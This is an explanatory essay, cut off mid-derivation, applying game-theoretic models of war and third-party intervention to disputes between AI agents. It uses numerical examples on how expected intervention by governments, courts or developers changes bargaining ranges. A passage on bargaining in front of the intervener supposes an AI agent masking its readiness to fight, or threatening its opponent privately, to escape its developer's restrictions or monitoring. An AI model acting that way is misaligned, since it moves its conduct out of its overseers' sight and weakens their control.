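# How the prospect of intervention by governments, courts and developers shapes bargaining between AI agents

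## The bargaining model and the three kinds of intervener

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals over many steps with little human direction. It normally acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. As companies and governments give more work to such agents, two agents will sometimes compete for the same thing, and each will have some way to impose losses on the other. Other parties may then intervene. A government can bar an agent from a market, a court can award the disputed asset to one side, and the company that runs the model behind an agent can switch the agent off. An agent that anticipates intervention has reason to bargain differently from one that doesn't, so the prospect of intervention can matter even if nobody intervenes.

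A dispute between agents is any contest over resources in which each can harm the other. In a commercial dispute, for example, the booking agents of two freight companies might both want the same berths at a busy port. Either could flood the port's system with reservations it plans to cancel, or bid up the prices the other pays. In a high-stakes dispute, two states might each put an AI agent in charge of a satellite network. Both agents claim the same orbital slots, and each could disable some of the other's satellites. Conflict is whatever the agents do to each other when they fail to agree, and it need not be violent, as in the port case.

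### The bargaining model

Most of the theory that bears on such disputes comes from the study of war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why wars recur even though both sides know beforehand that they are destructive. If two states can foresee roughly how a war would go, they could agree on a division that reflects the likely outcome and keep what the fighting would have destroyed. Explaining a war therefore requires showing why the two sides missed a deal that would have left both better off, not just that each expected to gain from fighting.

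Two sides, A and B, dispute something worth 1 in total. If they fight, A wins everything with probability *p*, and fighting costs A an amount *c*A and B an amount *c*B. A's conflict payoff, which is what it expects to get without a deal, is *p* − *c*A. B's is 1 − *p* − *c*B. So A will accept any share above *p* − *c*A, and B will accept any deal that gives A less than *p* + *c*B. The deals between those limits form the bargaining range. Its width is *c*A + *c*B, so whenever fighting costs anything, there are deals that both sides prefer to fighting. Fearon measures the costs relative to the stakes, so two states with little to gain from beating each other have high costs in this sense, even if a war would do little damage.

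In a base case with invented numbers, two agents contest a prize worth 100. Agent A would win a fight with probability 0.6, and fighting would cost A 10 and B 15. Fighting is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 15 = 25 to B. A therefore refuses anything below 50, and B refuses anything below 25, so B will not let A have more than 75. Any split that gives A between 50 and 75 is better for both than a fight, and the width of that range, 25, is the combined cost of fighting. The split they reach depends on how they bargain. If A can make one take-it-or-leave-it demand and knows B's costs, it asks for 75 and B accepts.

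Fearon needs three assumptions for this result: there is a true probability that A would win, and both sides recognise that there is one; neither side likes risk for its own sake; and the prize can be divided. He thought none of these especially demanding for states. Whether they hold for AI agents is open to argument, and the assumption about risk seems the least safe. Fearon defended it by arguing that leaders generally want to keep their territory and power, and he compared a leader who sought to risk them to a compulsive gambler. Nothing comparable guarantees that training will produce a cautious agent, and an agent that likes risk enough might prefer a gamble on the whole 100 to any split that B would grant.

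He also set aside the case of leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while their soldiers and citizens bear the costs. An AI agent could easily be in that position, since its principal bears the costs. The model should include only the costs that affect the agent's choices, and these may be smaller than the damage done.

### Why a deal can still fail

In the base case both agents know all the numbers. Usually each will have private information, something it knows about its own strength, costs or case and the other does not. Suppose A cannot tell whether conflict would cost B 15 or only 5. With a cost of 5, B expects 35 from a fight and will let A have no more than 65. A can demand 65 and be sure of getting it, or it can demand 75 and risk a fight that is worth 50 to it. If A puts the chance of the higher cost at 80 per cent, the bolder demand is worth 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 50 = 70. A makes it,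 and one time in five the two agents fight over a prize they could have divided. (The bolder demand pays whenever A thinks the higher cost more than 60 per cent likely.)

B could tell A what its costs are, but B does better by claiming the low cost whether or not it is true, so A learns nothing from the claim. Fearon shows that a costless announcement generally does not change the risk of war. In his example, from July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A signal carries information only if a less determined party would hesitate to send it. Mobilising troops is such a signal, but it also makes war more likely.

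Disagreement about strength can remove the bargaining range. If A thinks it has a 0.6 chance of winning, and B thinks it has a 0.7 chance because of a capability A has never seen, then A will accept no less than 50 and B no less than 55, which together exceed the prize of 100. Something similar happened before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even. Japan had the better intelligence service and knew how much its army had improved, but the Russians would have had no reason to believe this if Japan had told them.

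What a mediator can achieve depends heavily on which information is private. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024), a survey of the theory, shows that when the parties agree about strength and only their costs of fighting are private, a mediator can propose a split in proportion to strength, which is 60 to 40 in the base case. Each side accepts, whatever its costs, because it gets for certain what fighting would yield on average and avoids the costs of fighting. When strength itself is private, there may be no split that every possible opponent would accept. A strong party needs a large share to stay peaceful, but a weak one would feign strength to get the same share, and the way to discourage this is to attach some risk of war to asking for more.

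Baliga and Sjöström's conclusion that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace under those conditions is a little too general. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) cites a model by Fey and Ramsay in which a peaceful settlement exists if war is costly enough, because the amount being divided can then cover what the strongest possible version of each side would expect from fighting.

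Fearon's other main explanation, the commitment problem, does not depend on private information. It arises when both sides want a deal but one of them will later have reason to break it. Suppose the agents in the base case are bargaining over control of a computing cluster and agree on 60 for A and 40 for B. Next year A will run on a better model, and its chance of winning a fight will rise to 0.9. B's conflict payoff will then be 10 − 15 = −5, so B would give up the entire cluster rather than fight. B can foresee this. Leaving aside what B would earn from its share in the meantime, it gets 25 by fighting now and nothing by waiting, so it fights. Both agents would have preferred a 60–40 split that A could not reopen, but A cannot credibly promise one.

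Fearon explains that in preventive wars the declining side attacks because the rising side cannot commit to how it will act once it is stronger. The shift in power alone would not have been enough. Baliga and Sjöström describe a version in which the settlement itself causes the shift, because the party that receives the resources uses them to grow stronger. In some cases the parties can avoid the problem. A could pay B at once in something A cannot take back, and where strength grows smoothly with wealth, a series of short agreements may replace a long one. AI agents seem particularly exposed to the problem because an upgrade can change an agent's strength overnight and the other side may see it coming, though this is an inference rather than a finding.

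A third candidate is a prize that the parties cannot divide. Fearon found this possible in principle but not very convincing, because parties can usually pay each other, link the issue to another one or draw lots. He notes that Mafia families seem to have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Clifton describes a version of the lottery in which the parties run a war simulator they both trust once, and the simulated winner takes the prize with no damage done. But the loser then has to accept the result, and Powell (2006) argued for a similar reason that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem.

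Private information and commitment problems are therefore the two main causes of conflict between rational parties, but they cannot be used to predict a particular conflict. *War Is in the Error Term*, a response to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that once they hold, whether a given war breaks out is close to random.

### Three kinds of intervener

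The states in Fearon's model have no government above them. He contrasts them with groups inside a well-ordered state, where the threat of reprisal by a central government rules out organised violence or at least makes it very dangerous. AI agents are mostly in the second situation for now, because they run on hardware in some country's territory, act for principals who can be sued, and use models that a company maintains. An intervener is a government, court or developer that may step into a dispute between two agents.

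Unlike courts and developers, governments use force and regulation. They can act without being asked, and they can set rules for a whole class of agents before any dispute begins. They may also have a stake in the outcome. In the satellite case, the two governments are themselves the principals, so neither can serve as a neutral authority, and the dispute looks much more like the international politics Fearon had in mind than the quarrel over port berths does.

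A court acts only when somebody brings a case. It decides the case under existing law and usually relies on the state to enforce the ruling. Fearon notes in a footnote that his analysis "runs exactly parallel" to economic work on bargaining before a trial. Early studies in that field attributed litigation to differing expectations about the verdict, and later ones traced those expectations to private information about the strength of each side's case. In this parallel, the lawsuit takes the place of the war, the 0.6 in the base case becomes A's chance of winning at trial, and the costs become legal fees and delay.

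The developer, the company that trains or operates the model behind an agent, has direct control over one or both parties and can restrict, retrain or stop them. The theory of war has no equivalent, which would be an outsider able to rewrite a state's aims or turn off its army. A developer that controls both agents can settle the dispute by itself. If it controls only one, the other agent has good reason to regard it as part of the opposing side, and sometimes the developer is also the principal of the agent it controls.

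In the model, the prospect of any of these interventions changes the conflict payoffs by altering the chance of winning, the costs, or what the winner gets to keep. It affects the two causes of conflict differently. If a court would reliably hold A to the 60–40 split after its upgrade, B no longer has a reason to fight now, which solves the commitment problem. Private information is harder to remedy this way, since Baliga and Sjöström's result about private strength holds even when the parties can sign a binding treaty. The prospect of intervention may also create more private information. Fearon lists the intentions of third states among the things that one side may know more about than the other, and an agent could likewise know better than its opponent whether its own developer would step in.

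### Where the question arose

Clifton's paper, published in January 2020, is the research agenda of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent destructive conflict between advanced AI systems. It applied Fearon's explanations to transformative AI, by which Clifton means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He expected the losses from failed bargaining to grow with the power of the parties. He also thought that AI systems might differ from states and people in how well they can make credible commitments, modify themselves or build successors, and model one another. He acknowledged limits to the approach, warning that such systems may not behave like rational agents at all.

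Much of the agenda concerns commitments that work without an outside enforcer. For example, Tennenholtz (2004) described games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's source code. A program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself makes cooperation stable even in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where each player would otherwise do better by betraying the other. The same abilities are also dangerous, because two agents might race to bind themselves to threats. In the game of chicken, the driver who first throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but they crash if both do it at once.

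Clifton discusses outside enforcement only in passing. He mentions legal action as one of the risks a threatener runs. He notes that legally enforceable contracts seem to have brought large gains from trade, and that the law generally does not let people ask to be imprisoned if they fail to carry out a threat. He suggests that a third party trusted by both sides might estimate each side's chance of winning. The most direct evidence he cites is a 2017 experiment by Quek, in which people playing a laboratory game went to war much more often when commitments were not enforceable. This fits Fearon's account, but the subjects were people, not AI agents. Clifton does not work out how two AI agents would bargain if they expected a government, a court or a developer to intervene.

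The Center's newer model also leaves out the intervener. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) uses "bargaining" for any way that parties try to settle who gets a contested resource, including lawsuits, trading algorithms and talks between countries that are each building general AI. Two agents make commitments, then bargain, and may end in conflict if they have locked in incompatible demands. Third parties appear as observers or as a trusted channel through which the agents learn of each other's commitments, and the model does not represent the choices of human developers. DiGiovanni also assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that there is no private information. He grants that real agents will fall short of this, but doubts that it makes a qualitative difference to the most promising ways of preventing conflict. The credibility assumption does make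 a qualitative difference to the role of an enforcer, because agents whose promises are already fully credible have little need for one.

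## How an expected intervention changes what two agents can agree on

Suppose the two agents in the base case know that an intervener may stop their conflict and divide the prize itself. It steps in with probability *q*, gives A a share *s* and B the rest, and leaves the agents with intervention costs *k*A and *k*B, which can include fines, legal fees or time spent switched off during an inquiry. With probability 1 − *q* nobody comes and the agents fight as before. The intervener arrives before the fighting has done any damage. (If it arrives late, the agents have already paid some of the costs of fighting, and those belong in *k*A and *k*B as well.)

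### The new bargaining range

Each agent's conflict payoff is now an average of what it would get from a fight and what it would get from the intervener:

A: (1 − *q*)(*p* − *c*A) + *q*(*s* − *k*A)

B: (1 − *q*)(1 − *p* − *c*B) + *q*(1 − *s* − *k*B)

The prize is worth 1, and these payoffs add up to less than that. The shortfall is what the agents save by agreeing, so it is also the width of the bargaining range:

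width = (1 − *q*)(*c*A + *c*B) + *q*(*k*A + *k*B)

The width of the range depends on neither *p* nor *s*. If the intervener would give A a larger share, the least A will accept and the most B will concede rise by the same amount. A change in the imposed split therefore moves the range without changing its width.

In the base case a fight is worth 50 to A and 25 to B, and the range runs from 50 to 75. Suppose *q* is 0.5, the intervener gives 40 to A and 60 to B, and each agent loses 5 in the process. A then expects half of 50 plus half of 35, which is 42.5. B expects half of 25 plus half of 55, which is 40, so it will let A have up to 60. The range now runs from 42.5 to 60, which is better for B. It has also shrunk from 25 to 17.5, because the agents lose less from intervention than from a fight. If the intervener instead fines each agent 30 and they lose nothing else from intervention, the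 range runs from 30 to 72.5. The table adds some other invented cases, all with *q* at 0.5 except the first.

| Expected intervention | Least A will accept | Most B will concede | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 75 | 25 |
| 40 to A, costs of 5 each | 42.5 | 60 | 17.5 |
| 40 to A, fines of 30 each | 30 | 72.5 | 42.5 |
| 50 to A, costs of 5 each | 47.5 | 65 | 17.5 |
| 100 to A, costs of 5 each | 72.5 | 90 | 17.5 |
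| 40 to A, fine of 60 on A only | 15 | 57.5 | 42.5 |

The less the agents would lose from an intervention, the narrower the range of deals they would both accept. If intervention were certain and they would lose nothing by waiting for it, the range would have zero width. A narrow range does no harm in itself, since any positive width is enough for a deal when both agents know all the numbers. The width matters more when one of them has to guess.

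In the earlier example of private information, A thought there was an 80 per cent chance that a fight would cost B 15 rather than 5, made the bold demand, and ended up in a fight one time in five. If there is now a 50 per cent chance of intervention, which would cost each agent 5, A can safely demand 55 or boldly demand 60. The bold demand is worth 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 42.5 = 56.5, so A still makes it. The agents still fail to agree one time in five, although the intervener stops half of those conflicts. If intervention instead means a fine of 30 each, the safe demand rises to 67.5 and the bold one to 72.5. Failure to agree would leave A with only 30 on average, so the bold demand is worth 64. A therefore makes the safe demand, which B accepts whether a fight would cost it 5 or 15, and the agents avoid conflict.

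This works only if the agents take the fine into account. If fines fall on the principals and the agents ignore the fines, they bargain as though intervention were free, and the range of possible agreements is 45 to 57.5, which is narrower than it would be with no intervener.

### When the agents disagree about the intervener

So far both agents have put the same probability on intervention. Suppose instead that A is sure nobody will intervene, B is sure somebody will, and intervention would reduce each agent's payoff by 5. A demands at least 50, its payoff from a fight. B expects 60 − 5 = 55 from intervention, so it offers A at most 45. They can't agree, but they could if they shared either belief. If both were sure there would be no intervention, they could settle on between 50 and 75 for A, and if both were sure there would be, on between 35 and 45. Baliga and Sjöström quote the historian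 Geoffrey Blainey, who compared diplomats to merchants with a buying price and a selling price, and thought that war usually follows when conflicting estimates of bargaining power push those prices too far apart.

Only a large disagreement eliminates the bargaining range. If A rules out intervention, B must think it more than 83 per cent likely before the range disappears. Disagreement makes a deal harder only when each agent rates its own prospects higher than its opponent does. If instead A expected the intervener and B did not, A would settle for 35 and B would concede up to 75, so a deal would be easier than in the base case.

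Heavy fines can stop disagreement about whether intervention will come from removing the range of deals both agents would accept. With fines of 30 each, even if A rules out intervention and B is certain of it, they can still agree on any split that gives A between 50 and 70. Without such heavy fines, the range disappears because A would win 60 on average in a fight, before costs, but would get only 40 from the intervener. That difference of 20 is more than the combined 15 that fighting would cost A and intervention would cost B. If the intervener would instead impose a 60–40 split in A's favour, no disagreement about whether it will come could remove the range. So the further the imposed split is from the balance of strength, the more it matters that both agents predict the intervener's behaviour alike. This is a problem for courts, whose purpose is largely to decide cases on something other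 than strength.

The agents may also agree that there is a 50% chance of intervention but disagree about whom it will favour. If A expects the intervener to give it 70, and B expects A to get only 30, then A demands at least 57.5 and B offers at most 55, so they cannot reach a deal. Agents with different developers might well hold such beliefs if each has seen its own developer take its side before.

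If one agent knows better than the other whether an intervener will come and whom it will favour, that knowledge seems closer to private information about strength than about costs, because it concerns what both sides will get. This would make it harder for a mediator to deal with than private information about costs, such as an agent knowing only the size of its own fine.

B gains little by telling A that help is coming, since B would say so whether or not it were true. A statement from the intervener may be more credible. Trager shows in *Diplomatic Signaling among Multiple States* that disputes among more than two states allow costless ways of communicating intentions, including statements by a third party. This is more hopeful than Fearon's result about costless announcements between two opponents. A government or developer that publishes the conditions under which it will act could similarly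 bring the agents' estimates closer together, as long as they don't suspect it of exaggerating to prevent conflict.

### Cetinyan's argument that only the terms change

Relatively weak ethnic groups rebel against their governments about as often as strong ones do, which looks irrational. Cetinyan (2002), in *Ethnic Bargaining in the Shadow of Third-Party Intervention*, offered a bargaining explanation. When all the relevant actors behave strategically, differences in power, including access to outside intervention, should affect how a state treats a group but not how likely the group is to rebel. A government that knows a minority has a powerful ally abroad treats it better, which removes the extra reason to rebel that the ally would otherwise give it.

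In the base case, when A knows B's costs, an even chance of an intervention that costs each agent 5 lowers A's demand from 75 to 60, and B accepts either way. When B's costs are private, A's bold demand also falls by 15, and the chance of failing to agree stays at one in five. The fines are an exception because they change how much A loses when B rejects its demand.

Cetinyan predicted that worse treatment by the state would not go together with more outside intervention on a group's behalf, and found support for the model in Minorities at Risk, a data set on ethnic minorities. But *Ethno nationalist Triads* (2009), using a sample limited to Eurasia and northern Africa, reports that ethnic kin across the border did affect internal conflict, and were more likely to raise the risk when the excluded minority was relatively large. Smaller groups seemed less likely to rebel, and their kin abroad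 seemed to weigh the balance of power before getting involved. This is evidence against the claim that access to help changes only the terms of a bargain. It doesn't refute the bargaining logic, though, because kin who could offer support are a rough measure of the help a group expects.

Cetinyan's base-case conclusion holds only if both agents have roughly the same expectations of the intervener and can divide the stake and keep to the division. It also assumes that the intervener has no demands about the deal itself, and that nothing the agents do while bargaining changes whether it will intervene or whose side it will take. Political scientists have built models that drop these last two assumptions, but the models are about states and ethnic groups, so applying them to AI agents requires argument.

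### An intervener with demands of its own

*More dangerous than dyads* (Gallop, 2016) added a third party that cares about the outcome and can fight for it. Three states dispute a policy, represented as a point on a line. Each state has a favourite point, a level of strength and a cost of war, and the winner of a war sets the policy to its own favourite point. All three know these values, and any agreement they reach will hold, so neither private information nor a commitment problem can cause a war.

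In Gallop's model, three states receive an offer as if from an unbiased mediator, rather than one of them choosing it. The offer is a policy that would satisfy all three, if one exists. Each state then accepts or attacks one of the others, and if two of them fight, the third decides whether to join. With only two states, there is always a policy that both prefer to war, but with three there may be no policy that all of them prefer.

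One of Gallop's numerical examples has three states of equal strength, whose favourite policies are 0, 0.5 and 1. If the first fought the second alone, the policy would on average end up at 0.25. War would also do damage worth 0.125 to the first state, so it will accept a policy up to 0.375 rather than attack. If the first fought the third, the policy would on average end up at 0.5. That war would do damage worth 0.1 to the third state, so it will attack the first unless the policy is at least 0.4. No policy satisfies both states, because each possible war has its own average result. In a two-sided dispute, both parties compare an offer with the same war, but here the first state compares it with a war against the second, while the third compares it with a war against the first.

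The third state can also keep the peace. If the first state expects it to join a war against the second, the average result of that war rises to 0.5, and the first will accept anything up to 0.625. Policies from 0.4 to 0.625 now satisfy everyone. Gallop cites the Taiwan Strait as an example, arguing that China tolerates moderate policies because it does not believe it could invade without American intervention. But the threat of a third state joining can be too weak to prevent war. In another numerical example, the middle state is three times as strong as either of the others, so a joiner matters less and the first state's limit rises only from 0.175 to 0.36. The third state still insists on at least 0.4, so a war among all three becomes possible.

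Two agents and an intervener could be in a similar position. Suppose the agents running the two satellite networks are negotiating how much of a crowded orbit to leave empty, and a third government, whose own satellites pass through it, wants more left empty than either agent does. It is no longer enough for the agents to find a deal they both prefer to conflict, because the third government may act against a deal it dislikes.

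The result depends on the dispute being about policy. Gallop notes that when three parties simply divide a good, there is always a division that all three prefer to war, so an intervener who only wanted some of the port's berths would not make a deal impossible. In Gallop's model, the third party also risks losing the war it joins. A developer that can switch off both agents runs no such risk while its controls work, so the model fits governments better than developers.

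A third party had this effect in about 1.1 per cent of Gallop's simulations, where 75,051 of 6,888,000 combinations of strength, costs and preferences ended in war. That share depends on the values Gallop chose to try, so it is not a forecast. War was generally more common in the simulations when preferences were further apart. About 15 per cent of real militarised disputes with more than two participants became wars, compared with 2 per cent of those with two. Some of that difference may arise because serious disputes draw in more states.

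Gallop also points out that ignorance might sometimes help states reach an agreement. Even when no policy would satisfy all three states if they were fully informed, one of them may accept an offer because it overestimates the strength of the moderates. This is the same effect as in the two-agent case where A expected an intervener and B did not.

### Bargaining in front of the intervener

An agent may need to look dangerous to its opponent and reasonable to the intervener. *War and diplomacy on the world stage* (Wolford, 2020) models the corresponding problem for states. One state has private information about its willingness to fight, and diplomatic opposition from a third party would make a war harder for it to wage. The state can avoid that opposition by showing restraint, but restraint may fail to convince its enemy that it would fight if pushed.

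The effect of this pressure depends on its size. When opposition would raise the cost of war only modestly, it discourages states from risky bluffs, which makes their threats easier to believe. When opposition would raise the cost a great deal, a state that is willing to fight may hide this to keep its diplomatic support. The risk of war then rises because the state withholds a credible warning from the enemy. Wolford also finds that war is more likely when third parties believe the state to be generally restrained. This may be because such a state can keep its support just by acting mildly, and the enemy learns very little from mild behaviour.

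This is compatible with the worked case in which heavy fines made A cautious, because those fines followed from the conflict itself, whichever side had seemed more aggressive beforehand. In Wolford's model, the third party's opposition depends on what it believes about one side. A developer that restricts any agent that sounds ready to fight may therefore get agents that sound mild, and an opponent that believes they are mild will demand too much. A penalty for actual conflict seems less likely to have this effect. An agent might try to avoid the problem by threatening its opponent in private, but it cannot do so if its developer reads all its messages.

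Coalition partners can weaken a threat more directly. The Strauss Center's *Showing Restraint, Signaling Resolve* (2014) summarises an earlier article by Wolford on powerful states whose coalition partners ask for limits on military operations in return for cooperating. Wolford argued that the weaker signal sent by these limits does not always encourage conflict, and that partners can raise or lower the chance of war depending on the target's strength.

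The agents may also use the dispute to influence whose side an outsider takes in future. *Fighting to Be Friends* models a state that wants an alliance with a patron that doubts whether their interests match. The state can reassure the patron by conceding more to the patron's existing allies and demanding more from its rivals. This can lead to war even when the stake is perfectly divisible, there is no commitment problem, and the states that fight have complete information about each other. One example the paper gives is China's intervention in the Korean War.

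In the base case without an intervener, A and B together save 25 by not fighting. Suppose B could win lasting support worth 30 from a powerful outsider by fighting A. A fight would then be worth 25 + 30 = 55 to B, so B would concede no more than 45. A would still want 50, so they could not agree. Any reward above 25 has this result. Cetinyan's conclusion fails here because B can earn the outsider's support by fighting.

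### Biased and neutral interveners

By the formula alone, a biased intervener is no more dangerous than a neutral one. An even chance that the intervener will give A the whole prize, at a cost of 5 to each agent, produces a range of 72.5 to 90. That range is very bad for B but as wide as the one under a 40–60 split. Biased penalties work the same way. Fining A 60 and B nothing leaves the range as wide as fining each of them 30, but moves it 15 points against A.

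Even a neutral intervention can change the terms. A court that knew nothing about the parties and always split prizes equally would be neutral in the ordinary sense. An even chance of such a ruling, again at a cost of 5 each, moves the range of possible agreements from 50–75 to 47.5–65, because A would have done better in a fight than under the ruling.

Bias becomes more dangerous when it changes how the favoured side behaves. In a model of civil war by Sambanis, Skaperdas and Wohlforth (2017), having a foreign patron emboldens local actors to pursue their aims violently. Sambanis and colleagues argue that ethnic polarisation is not usually enough for war without the prospect of intervention, and they present statistical evidence that outside interventions cause conflicts to escalate. On Cetinyan's reasoning, the government should have foreseen the patron's help and offered better terms.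 But the two models also differ in other ways. Intervention in the civil war model sets off war in combination with other factors, chiefly ethnic identity, so the model doesn't isolate how a biased intervener would affect two parties who care only about dividing a prize.

An emboldened side can also deter its opponent. Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk because someone else is expected to limit the loss. In *Inducing Deterrence through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts*, Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2013) accept that alliances may create moral hazard, since allies do not bear the full cost of actions that can lead to war. But they show that moral hazard can also produce deterrence and so avoid a costly conflict. A challenger that expects a protected target to resist has reason to leave it alone. In the base case, this would require A to know about the protection. The example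 in which A ruled out intervention shows what happens if A doesn't know.

The intervener can limit the danger by attaching conditions to its help. Fang, Johnson and Leeds (2014), in *To Concede or to Resist*, used a three-player model to show that a target's alliances affect both what a challenger demands and how the target responds, in ways that often lead to peace. An ally can encourage the target to resist, but it can also threaten to withhold help if the target rejects reasonable demands.

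Such a condition can prevent conflict in the earlier example, where A was sure that nobody would intervene and wanted at least 50, while B was sure of help and offered at most 45. Suppose the intervener tells B that it will step in only if B has first offered A 52. If B offers less, it must fight alone, which is worth 25 to it, so it offers 52 and keeps 48. A still believes that nobody would intervene, but it accepts because 52 is more than it expects from a fight.

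For this to work, the intervener must be able to see what B offered, and B must believe that the intervener would stay out. The first condition is probably easier to meet with AI agents than with states, since a developer can often read the negotiation. The second may be harder to meet. A developer that is also B's principal loses whatever B loses, so B has reason to doubt that the developer would stay out and let A take the prize. A government with no stake in the dispute could make the same threat more believably.

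## How expected intervention changes preparation and risk-taking before a dispute

In the base case, the agents were already in a dispute and their strengths were fixed. Before a dispute, an agent can choose whether to challenge the other and whether to build up its strength first. Both choices depend partly on what it expects an intervener to do.

Suppose an old arrangement gives B 30 of the prize of 100. Without an intervener, a fight is worth 25 to B, so B leaves the arrangement alone. If there is an even chance of an intervention that gives B 60 and reduces each agent's payoff by 5, a fight is worth 40 to B, so B now has reason to challenge the arrangement.

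### Kuperman's argument

The idea of moral hazard comes from insurance. Kuperman (2008), in *The Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention*, gives the example of car theft. A driver with insurance may park somewhere cheaper and less secure, and a driver whose policy would pay more than the car is worth may even arrange the theft. Kuperman calls the first driver's behaviour irresponsible and the second's fraudulent, and he thinks the prospect of humanitarian intervention encourages both. A group may take up arms because it expects outsiders to deter the state or come to the rescue. Or it may attack officials to provoke reprisals against its own civilians because it expects the reprisals to bring outsiders in. The prospect of rescue can encourage risk-taking even when rescue isn't certain. Kuperman notes that lenders make reckless loans to risky countries because the International Monetary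 Fund often, though not always, bails those countries out.

He starts from the claim that most mass killing by states is retaliation for a rebellion. In one survey he cites, the victims' group had first challenged the state's authority in at least 30 of 44 cases between 1943 and 1988. Most groups that suffer discrimination do not take that risk. In 1995, only 22 of 268 such groups were in serious armed rebellion. He argues that the expectation of rescue makes rebellion look less dangerous and more likely to succeed. But help usually comes too late, or is too weak, to protect the civilians, so some killing happens that would not have happened otherwise.

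Kuperman tested this on Bosnia and Kosovo by interviewing at least a dozen leaders of each group that rebelled. In 1991 and 1992, Bosnia's Muslim leaders agreed first to stay in what was left of Yugoslavia and later to a European plan for ethnic cantons, but withdrew from both agreements. They expected secession to bring a Serb attack, and the official in charge of secret arms purchases said they knew they were "very, very, very weak". Kuperman concludes that they seceded anyway because they expected outside help. About 100,000 people died before the Muslims accepted a partition in 1995 that resembled the plan they had rejected.

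Kosovo's Albanians peacefully endured much harsher treatment for most of the 1990s, and their militants launched a full rebellion only in 1998. A founder of the rebel army told Kuperman that its attacks had no military value. An Albanian negotiator said everyone realised that "the more civilians die, intervention comes nearer". In autumn 1998, an American threat of air strikes halted a Serbian campaign that had almost defeated the rebels, who used the ceasefire to regroup.

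Kuperman's claim is about what prompted the killing, and the forces that did it are still responsible. His interviews, which he checked against press reports and political opponents' accounts, are good evidence of what the rebels believed but weaker evidence of what would have happened without any prospect of intervention. He also chose two cases in which war did break out.

### Replies to the argument

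Cetinyan's objection applies here, because a government that expects its opponents to get help should offer them better terms. Kuperman gives several reasons why it might not. When intervention is uncertain, each side may expect to win. A government may also fight to deter other groups from rebelling, and leaders may gain personally from a war that harms their own people. The first reason is the same disagreement that removed the bargaining range in the earlier example, where A ruled out intervention and B counted on it. So moral hazard can explain why a weak party makes a challenge, but not why the stronger party fails to offer terms that would prevent a fight.

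Some critics doubt that this is moral hazard. In economics, moral hazard arises because the insurer cannot see what the insured person does. An armed secession is visible, so an intervener could refuse to help whoever started the fight, and the theory needs to explain why it helps anyway. Some Albanians told Kuperman that Western officials had privately encouraged them to fight. Where that is true, the outsiders were closer to sponsors than to insurers. Bílková, in *Some Caution, Please*, also warns against borrowing the term too hastily and suggests redefining it to account for, among other things, the likelihood of genocidal violence.

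The wider record is mixed. Critics point out that ethnic conflict declined after about 1993, just as humanitarian intervention was becoming an accepted norm. That decline is hard to reconcile with Kuperman's argument, though much else changed in those years. He sees the same moral hazard in Darfur, where most rebel factions rejected a peace agreement in 2006. African Arguments' *R2P in Theory and Politics (3)* (2009) partly supports him, describing talk of armed intervention as a secondary reason the peace talks failed and ranking the obstinacy of the Sudanese government's delegation high among the other reasons.

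Refusing to intervene is also risky, since it may leave the stronger side with nothing to fear. *Interventions and Conflict Incentives* (2009) calls this the "insufficient deterrence" problem and suggests that the best policy may be to intervene at random, because a predictable policy can encourage whichever side it favors. Kuperman would keep intervention but withhold it from rebels unless the state's retaliation was grossly disproportionate. He would also spend far more on persuading states to address the grievances of peaceful groups.

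Kydd and Straus (2013), in *The Road to Hell?*, studied the disagreement with a bargaining model in which a third party can impose a sanction or join the war. Critics say intervention encourages rebellion by strengthening the weaker side and reducing the losses from war. Kydd and Straus show that a third party can reduce these effects if it is fairly neutral and if decision makers face other penalties for atrocities. This is probably because penalizing whoever orders a massacre deters the massacre without promising the rebels a better result if they fight. Under these conditions, they conclude, a stronger commitment to intervene should lower the expected level of atrocities.

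### A model of hidden arming

The outsider in Kydd and Straus's model does not affect the weaker side's incentive to arm. *Third Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) adds an earlier stage for arming. Its two players are a leader, such as a government, and a challenger, such as a rebel group, who correspond to A and B in the base case. The prize is now worth 1, and the letters *s* and *k* have new meanings.

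B first decides whether to arm, at a cost *k*. A then makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer without knowing what B decided. If B rejects it, they fight. An armed ("strong") challenger wins with probability *s*, and a share *ℓ* of the prize survives the war. An unarmed ("weak") challenger wins with probability *w*, and a share *h* survives. Arming raises B's chance of winning but makes the war more destructive, so *s* is greater than *w* and *ℓ* is less than *h*.

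In an example with invented values, *k* = 0.05, *s* = 0.45, *w* = 0.2, *ℓ* = 0.6 and *h* = 0.8. A war is worth *sℓ* = 0.27 to an armed B, before subtracting the cost of its arms, and *wh* = 0.16 to an unarmed B. A therefore has two sensible offers, a high offer of 0.27, which B will accept whether or not it has armed, and a low offer of 0.16, which B will accept only if it is unarmed.

Neither side can settle on one course of action. If A were sure that B had armed, it would make the high offer, and B could have saved the cost of arming. If A were sure that B had not armed, it would make the low offer, and B would do better to arm and fight for 0.27 − 0.05 = 0.22. So each side has to be unpredictable, choosing between its options with fixed probabilities, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. Meirowitz and colleagues add that the players need not actually randomize, because the probabilities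 can also represent each side's uncertainty about the other's exact payoffs.

Each side's probabilities must make the other's two options equally good, since otherwise the other would pick the better one. B gets 0.22 if it arms, whichever offer A makes. If it doesn't arm, it gets 0.27 from the high offer and 0.16 from the low one. B therefore does equally well on average from arming and not arming when A makes the low offer (0.27 − 0.22) / (0.27 − 0.16) = 45.5 per cent of the time.

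For A, the low offer saves 0.11 if B is unarmed. If B is armed, the low offer leads to a war that leaves A with 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.33, instead of the 0.73 it would keep by making the high offer, which is a loss of 0.40. A is indifferent when B arms 0.11 / (0.11 + 0.40) = 21.6 per cent of the time. War happens only when B has armed and A makes the low offer, so its probability is 0.216 × 0.455, or 9.8 per cent. In general:

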